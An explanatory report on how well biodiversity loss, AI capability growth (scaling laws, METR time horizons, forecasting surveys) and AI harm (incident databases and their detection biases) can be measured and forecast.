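Land snails suit this approach because their shells can last long after the animals die. Nineteen species from one snail family once lived only on the Pacific island of Rurutu. Searchers checked the remaining native vegetation and found only empty shells. An insect species that died out there would probably have left no identifiable remains.

In an earlier study, a team that included Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine drew a random sample of 200 from the roughly 30,000 known species of land snail and asked experts about each one. On a later reassessment of the data, 10 to 17% of land snail species may have gone extinct. Cowie and colleagues extended this to all known species by making three assumptions:

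1. All other species on land and in fresh water have died out at the same rate as land snails.
2. Three quarters of all species live on land or in fresh water.
3. Losses in the sea are small enough to ignore.

The arithmetic is then short:

0.75 × 10% = 7.5% and 0.75 × 17% ≈ 13%

An estimated 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly 2 million known species have been lost since around 1500, or about 7.5% to 13%. The Red List records 882 species as extinct, or 0.04%.

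A sample of 200 is fairly small, so if 10% of it was extinct, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 15%. The claim about the sea is easier to accept, because the same researchers found only three extinct marine molluscs, and three more possibly extinct, among some 44,000 species. The first assumption, which they themselves call bold, is the weakest step.

There are good reasons to doubt that snails are typical. Many live on a single island or limestone outcrop, so one rat invasion or quarry can wipe out a species. Insects that fly well tend to have larger ranges, and Cowie and colleagues concede that butterflies and dragonflies seem to have lost fewer species. But 53% of the beetle species in one random sample had been found in only one place, compared with 33% of the land snails. Those beetles may have tiny ranges, or people may not have looked for them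 elsewhere.

Changing only the rate for insects changes the total a great deal, because insects account for about 1.05 million of the 1.5 million species that the calculation places on land or in fresh water.

| Assumed extinction rate | Insects lost | All species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Insects like land snails (10–17%) | 105,000–179,000 | 150,000–255,000 |
| Insects like birds and mammals (1.5%) | about 16,000 | 61,000–93,000 |
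| Insects at a tenth of the bird and mammal rate | about 1,600 | 47,000–78,000 |
| All land and freshwater species like birds and mammals | about 16,000 | about 23,000 |

The estimate in the bottom row is about a tenth of the one in the top row, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. But even the bottom estimate is 26 times the number on the Red List, so the record is certainly too short. The figure of 150,000 to 260,000 is best read as an estimate that assumes snails are typical.

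A more cautious calculation uses only the extinctions that Cowie and colleagues could name. They counted 638 extinct molluscs, more than twice as many as the IUCN. Dividing by all of the roughly 80,000 known species, which assumes that every species they did not screen is still alive, gives 16 extinctions per million species per year. Estimates of the rate before humans are mostly between 0.1 and 2. So the claim that extinction has sped up does not depend on the snail extrapolation.

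### Extinctions without a trace

All these figures cover only described species. Perhaps 80% of insect species still have no name, and some of them have surely died out already, a few while their specimens sat unexamined in museum drawers. In *Dark extinctions in a rapidly changing world*, Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2026) call extinctions missing from the Red List "dark extinctions" and identify ten sources of gaps and biases in how people document losses.

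An earlier estimate of extinctions among undescribed species covered only vertebrates. According to Faunalytics' *Can We Measure Extinction Of Undiscovered Species?*, the researchers assumed that discovered and undiscovered species are equally likely to die out. On that assumption, the undiscovered share of extinctions ranges from 15% among birds to 59% among freshwater fish. At 59%, the true total would be about 2.4 times the known one. The assumption probably makes the estimate too low, because undiscovered species are likely to be rare or confined to a small area, and such species die out more easily.

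The record of extinctions can miss parasites entirely. In 2020 IUCN listed 373 extinct vertebrates and their close relatives, but none of the parasites that lived on them. When conservationists moved the little spotted kiwi to islands without predators, they saved the bird, but a louse that lived only on it died out.

*Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* (University of Vienna, 2026), by the same group, proposes that IUCN assess whole groups with statistical models, include human-caused extinctions from before 1500, and reduce the number of Data Deficient species. It also recommends that IUCN revise its criteria where they undercount and openly acknowledge dark extinctions in its assessments. The first proposal would make the Red List partly a model-based estimate. That might make the list more accurate, but critics who trust it because it contains only documented cases would lose their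 reason for trusting it.

### Has the rate already peaked?

An incomplete record can still show a trend, provided that its gaps stay roughly constant. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 recorded extinctions of plants and animals in *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025). Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have declined since. (Arthropods are insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives.)

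Saban and Wiens also argue that these losses are a poor guide to future ones. About 65% of the extinct species lived only on islands, where the most common cause was an invasive species such as a rat, pig or goat. On the continents, three quarters of the extinctions were in rivers and lakes, according to Mongabay. Most species threatened today live on the mainland, and habitat destruction is the main danger to them. Saban and Wiens found that groups with many past extinctions did not reliably have many threatened species now.

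Extinctions caused by invasive species should follow a different course from those caused by habitat loss. Rats that reach an island can quickly kill off its ground-nesting birds. Few vulnerable species then remain, so the extinction rate falls, whatever is happening to forests elsewhere. Clearing a continental forest shrinks many populations at once, and as the dispute over extinction debt showed, some of them may take decades to disappear. Mongabay reports that extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from invasive species and overharvesting have declined. The total rate can therefore fall while extinctions from habitat loss rise, and those may be the ones that matter for the future.

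People who extrapolate island losses to the whole world may exaggerate, but people who take comfort from the falling extinction rate are also extrapolating from islands. Wiens takes little comfort from it, and said in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that climate change could still destroy 30 or 40% of all species within the next 100 years. That forecast has to come from models, because nothing in the record of the past 500 years would lead to it.

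The dispute with Cowie began before the paper on the 912 species. Early in 2025, Wiens and Saban published an opinion piece questioning whether a sixth mass extinction was under way. A mass extinction is usually defined as the loss of at least three quarters of all species in a geologically short time, which has happened five times before. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine replied that Wiens and Saban had divided the known extinctions by all known species instead of by evaluated species. Cowie told the Arizona Daily Star (2025) that about 300 of roughly 6,000 evaluated mollusc species are extinct, or 5%. Dividing by all known mollusc species gives less than 0.4%.

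Cowie and colleagues also objected that playing down a mass extinction helps people who would happily let it happen. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how many species have died out.

Wiens and Saban answered in August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. The title is fair in one sense, because Cowie and colleagues had written in 2022 that, on the three-quarters definition, the event "has not yet occurred". But they also thought it had probably started, and a low count of extinctions today can't refute that.

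A month later, Wiens and Saban (2025) gave the most detailed answer to the objection about coverage. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, they found 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species), equal to 0.45% of the genera in which IUCN had assessed at least one species. The share was below 0.2% among ray-finned fish, amphibians, and lizards and snakes, where IUCN has covered 86 to 100% of genera, so poor coverage can't explain the low figures there. Across 11 classes of animals, they found no significant link between how much of a class IUCN had assessed and how much of it was extinct.

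This reply is good for vertebrates but weaker for insects and other arthropods, because IUCN has assessed only 3% of arthropod genera. Eleven classes are also too few to rule out a moderate link. And because a genus survives as long as one of its species does, the count of extinct genera can stay low while many species disappear.

The delay in listing extinctions affects the date of the peak, but neither side's choice of denominator does. A species that vanished in 1910 has had a century to be listed, while one that vanished in 2000 may still be waiting, which makes recent decades look better than they were. Wiens and Saban provide a partial check by repeating their analysis with 37 "possibly extinct" genera included. Those genera disappeared fastest in the 1960s. Adding them raised the figures for some later decades, but the three worst decades were still the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. So the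 early peak is probably real among the groups that people watch. It is less certain how steeply the rate has fallen since then, and for most invertebrates nobody knows whether it has fallen at all.

### When a warning works

Wiens gives conservation as one reason for the decline. If that is right, the record understates the original danger. For example, if biologists correctly warn that 100 species will die out unless someone acts, and conservationists save 70 of them, the record will show only 30 extinctions.

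Some rescues are easy to identify, such as those of the little spotted kiwi and the numbat, a small Australian marsupial that foxes and feral cats had nearly eliminated. Poisoned bait, fences and captive breeding have helped establish at least five more self-sustaining numbat populations, though the numbat still occupies only 0.04% of its original range in southern Australia. Green turtles are recovering worldwide thanks to conservation, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

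A broader review by Penny Langhammer and colleagues in 2024 covered 665 trials of conservation measures. Mongabay reports that about two thirds of the measures either improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. These results can't be converted into a number of species saved, because most declining populations belong to species that would have survived a while longer anyway. Slowing a decline is also a success, but it doesn't appear in a count of extinctions.

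Conservation also distorts comparisons between groups. Birds and mammals have the best records, but they also get much of the conservation money and attention. Cowie and colleagues point out that extrapolating from them to other species will therefore underestimate the losses.

But "the warning worked" is a convenient excuse for a wrong forecast. The claim is credible when somebody can name the species, the threat and the measure that removed the threat. It can't explain the whole decline in extinctions since the early 1900s, because most modern conservation programmes began decades after the peak.

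### Would anyone notice a mass extinction?

Losses so far are well below three quarters of all species, even on the highest estimate from the snails. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinctions fall far short of those that followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but they think the present episode has probably surpassed most others since then.

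Strona and Bradshaw (2026), in *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, asked whether biologists could confirm such an event while it was happening. They took current estimates of the loss, from 0.004 to 0.053% of all species a year, and projected them forward. If a fixed share *r* of the remaining species disappears each year, the time until only a quarter are left is roughly

t = ln 4 / r

With r = 0.00053 this gives about 2,600 years, and with r = 0.00004 about 35,000 years, close to their range of 2,604 to 34,808 years. Both periods are short by geological standards but far longer than any government plans for.

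Whether anyone would notice the extinctions depends on how many species exist and how quickly taxonomists describe them. Strona and Bradshaw considered totals from under 1.8 million to 163.2 million animal species, and estimated that taxonomists describe about 13,110 a year, a rate that rises by about 77 each year. With 1.8 million species and the slowest loss, about 72 would die out in the first year, but with 163.2 million and the fastest loss, about 86,000 would, more than six times as many as taxonomists describe in a year. Most of those species would die out unnamed, and the list of known species could keep growing.

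Comparing discoveries with extinctions is misleading, because describing a species adds it to the catalogue without increasing the number of species that exist. Wiens makes this comparison in the University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*, calling it good news that new descriptions far outpace recorded extinctions, which run at about 10 a year.

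Strona and Bradshaw put the risk of failing to recognise a mass extinction at 49% across all the combinations they tried. That figure depends on the totals, discovery rates and loss rates they chose to combine, and on how much weight each combination received, so it is not the chance that a mass extinction is happening unnoticed now. Including more scenarios with a hundred million undescribed species, for example, would presumably have raised it. The ranges are also extremely wide, because nobody knows the number of species to within a factor of ten. A figure of 49% is therefore too precise, but the calculation does establish that a mass extinction could escape notice under many plausible assumptions.

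Some researchers would rather track rarity and population decline than wait for extinctions. The World Economic Forum's *Why we might not know if the Earth is experiencing a mass extinction* (2015) describes an argument that the spread of rarity may allow a better comparison with past crises. Many species in the modern ocean are now so rare that they no longer play their former ecological roles. Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich replied similarly to Wiens and Saban, telling Science News that steep population declines matter more than whether the last individual is still alive. Biologists can measure such declines while there is still time to reverse them, but only in species that are already being monitored.

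## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than forecasts about extinctions, because developers publish test scores within months, while confirming an extinction requires proof that the last individual has died. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. By 2025, the forecasts of a group that followed the field closely were about right. Other methods have rarely been more accurate than extending the recent trend, although the trend has steepened more than once. Predictions about jobs and products that named a date have been less accurate, and some famous ones were years too early.

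### Predicting the loss

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results to get the *loss*. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39.

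A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts the loss before anyone trains the model. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to many smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

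Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times the computing power, and the predicted loss is 1.81.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss averages prediction error over many tokens, so it doesn't show which problems a model can solve. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it will finish 36% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. A small,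 smooth improvement in prediction can therefore produce a sudden jump in skill, and the scaling law doesn't show where the jump will come. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, so anyone who followed only the loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

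### Measuring skill in hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures skill more directly. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

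1. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempted the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.
3. Each AI system attempts each task six times.
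4. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures.

The curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When p is 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. With an illustrative β of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of three minutes. The three-minute figure is an extrapolation along the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

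A time horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually finishes faster than a person would, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

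### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR (2026) reports that, on its original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent models have improved faster. On a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for the current rate, but small differences in the doubling time greatly affect forecasts.

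| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 24 months | A 5-hour horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 320 hours |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 116 times | 580 hours |

After two years, the rate in the first row gives tasks that take a little longer than a working week, and the rate in the second gives tasks that take two working months. The rates differ mostly because they cover different periods. Starting the trend line in 2019 produces a very different forecast from starting it in 2024, and forecasters can't tell from the curve which start is right.

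The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the measured times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it had.

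Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, ask the more basic question of whether a tenfold increase in the horizon always represents the same increase in difficulty. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to say how much capability each doubling represents.

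### What forecasters expected in 2022

The trend methods need no human judgment once someone has chosen the data and the curve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested human judgment in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

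| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. One such miss could easily be bad luck, since outcomes with a 20% chance happen one time in five, but four are harder to explain that way. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, though, so the result is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' at about 1 in 32,000.

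The forecasters overestimated both green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no sign of beating the rule of extending the trend.

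The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasting records therefore do not settle the disagreement over human extinction. This was a weak test, however, because the groups' scores differed very little and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may be unrelated to skill at judging AI. More questions resolve in 2030.

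### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the 421 responses with the outcomes.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
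| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

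The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath forecast deserves less credit because OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was open, and some respondents answered after that. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Some respondents had based their forecasts on how hard that test looked instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

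The revenue forecasts were further off. The survey's starting figure was out of date (the true one was about $6.4 billion), but that does not fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

The people who made this mistake took advanced AI seriously. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those who expected them later, so once again accuracy over a year or so didn't favour either view of the longer term.

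Some of the most committed forecasters have overestimated AI progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench because they expected more progress than occurred. A third, Jonas Vollmer, made the same mistake on SWE-bench Verified. All three still finished in the top 41 of 413 forecasters.

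The group ran a new survey for 2026, which can't be scored until the year is over. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. A few weeks later, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had already judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

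Her method was reasonable. She started from the seven-month doubling time, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. A four-month doubling time would have implied nearly 50 hours, above the top of her range, so using the wrong rate can make a forecast badly wrong within a year.

It is hard to say exactly how wrong she was, because the measurements had become so imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

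### When the trend bends

A trend line can fit for years and then fail when developers change how they build the systems. The clearest recent case is the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on the same hidden sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line for nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new line gives 0.12.

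The size of the jump depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the code sample was small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

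A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research almost at once. If so, the slow period was the unusual one, and extrapolating from the fast period would be as much of a mistake as extrapolating from the slow one was. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss also fell faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

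Two indexes that combine the results of many tests show no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of written reasoning, which raises test scores without lowering the loss.

Test scores also began to rise faster in 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found a speed-up around then on most of the measures it examined, but not on one that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist adds that only OpenAI sped up at first. Anthropic had a similar speed-up in late 2025, when its pace roughly doubled. The industry's best score passed from one company to the other, so a single trend line through the best scores hides two separate speed-ups.

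The best score on a test can jump when a single model is released. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey. Respondents therefore started from very different scores depending on whether they answered the survey before or after o3's release.

Trend lines are still useful, since they have been at least as accurate as most people who ignored them. But a fitted trend reflects only the methods that developers had already used. The flood curve for the river Ahr had a similar weakness, because it relied on small winter floods to predict large summer ones.

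### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By then another company, Waymo, was carrying paying passengers in cars with no driver, so driverless taxis did arrive, but later and on a much smaller scale than Musk had predicted.

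The forecasts that AI would replace radiologists and drivers were both based on its performance at a task. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A self-driving car has to handle rare events, and one that drives safely on 99% of trips is far too dangerous to sell. Success rates of 50% or even 80% are therefore a poor guide to when such products will be ready.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about time horizons. Naam compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which is about 12 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a different index, not from a METR measurement. Staff may also give an AI tasks that nobody could complete,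 an objection Naam discusses.

A gap of more than a hundredfold is still too large to ignore, and METR's own results are consistent with it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. People who treat the horizon as a measure of all work, which METR never claimed it was, are extrapolating from one kind of task to another as well as from the present to the future.

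### From ability to harm

Even perfectly accurate forecasts of test scores would not be enough to estimate expected harm, because expected harm is exposure multiplied by harm per unit of exposure, and test scores measure neither.

Exposure depends on how much people use the systems. Revenue is a rough measure of use, and the 2025 survey's median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. If use grew in line with revenue, a harm estimate based on that forecast would have been too low by nearly half, even if the forecasts of test scores had been perfect.

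Harm per use is harder to estimate from a test. A driverless car causes harm when it fails, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so even a low success rate can be dangerous. If an AI succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. A 50% time horizon is the wrong measure in both cases. The harm also depends on the attackers and the defences.

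Epoch AI also distinguishes test scores from effects in the world. RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research. In the 2025 survey, the question most closely related to harm was whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings, including the one for help with biological weapons. Respondents gave that increase a 30% chance, and it happened. But the rating is a judgment about what a model could help someone do, and the survey had no question about how many people AI would hurt.

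## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

Nobody knows how many people AI has harmed, so people usually count the incidents in public databases, which draw mostly on news reports. That number has risen steeply, but it would also rise if people used AI more, journalists wrote about it more or database editors searched harder. It is best read as a minimum for how much has gone wrong. Whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use depends on the amount of harm per use. The few attempts to estimate this suggest that it has fallen while the total has grown, though the evidence for the fall is weaker than it looks from the figures.

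### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it fits. An allegation is enough, so the database includes claims from lawsuits that no court has decided. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about one.

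The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection using software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards that could plausibly have led to an incident, and irrelevant stories. The software processes the news four days at a time, so it can record a follow-up article published a week later as a second event.

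The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID had for all of 2025.

Many of the monitor's entries are hazards or repeats. In mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, took the monitor's records that month, removed those in which AI had not contributed to harm, and merged duplicates. That left 6,129 incidents that were not in the two hand-edited databases they also used.

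The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although their number has risen in the same records. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because the number of news stories measures how much attention AI gets, not how much people use it.

People sometimes cite a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a third count, but it reuses the AIID's records. Language models label each record by cause, type of harm and severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently labelled ten incidents to see how well people agree. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the experts' final verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts had agreed only weakly. The test was small, but its result is a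 reason to distrust any chart of "severe" incidents over time.

Even a carefully edited incident record can mix researchers' demonstrations with cases of real harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged 602 candidate reports about AI agents (systems that act through software tools) into 487 records, 38% of which involved real harm to somebody. But 285 of the records came from researchers who had disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the 38% would fall even if just as many people were harmed.

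### Totals that keep changing

The AIID keeps adding incidents from past years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026. The first 100 include 32 about events in 2025 and eight about earlier events, such as a June 2021 arrest in Maryland allegedly based on a facial recognition match. Those 32 alone would add 9% to Stanford HAI's count of 362 incidents for 2025.

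Some late entries come from deliberate searches. AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search older local news for incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton's previous roundup describes similar searches of news from across the Balkans, which found scam videos from 2023 and 2024. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. Kosovo has so many records because Atherton searched its news, and a similar search would presumably find many in other countries that English-language media ignore.

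The latest year has had the least time to collect late entries, so growth looks slower than it was. More searching by editors can have the opposite effect. The database gained 108 records in the three months covered by Atherton's winter roundup, 109 in the next three and 148 in the three after that. More searching could account for that whole increase.

### From an event to a record

Suppose police arrest a man because a facial recognition system has confused him with someone else. The detection probability is the chance that an event like this enters the record. It is the product of the chances of passing each of several filters. Mengesha and colleagues describe six such filters.

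1. **Detection:** somebody has to notice that the police have the wrong man.
2. **Attribution:** somebody has to find out that the software caused the mistake.
3. **Recording:** a record of what happened has to exist and survive.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist.
5. **Capture:** a contributor or a program has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

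If each filter lets through half of the events that reach it, the database will record one in every 64 wrongful arrests. If each lets through 80%, it will record about one in four. The count would then be nearly 17 times as high for the same number of wrongful arrests.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate a trend in real wrongful arrests of this kind. Campaigners had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press. Nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police use the software.

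Incident counts readily capture events that are sudden, strange and obviously related to AI, especially if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. A chatbot that shocks an American user may be in the news within a day. Slow, diffuse harm is rarely counted. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern.

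Fraud gives some idea of how many incidents go unreported. According to research based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Such complaints would then understate the number of victims by a factor of about 20, and most complaints never become news.

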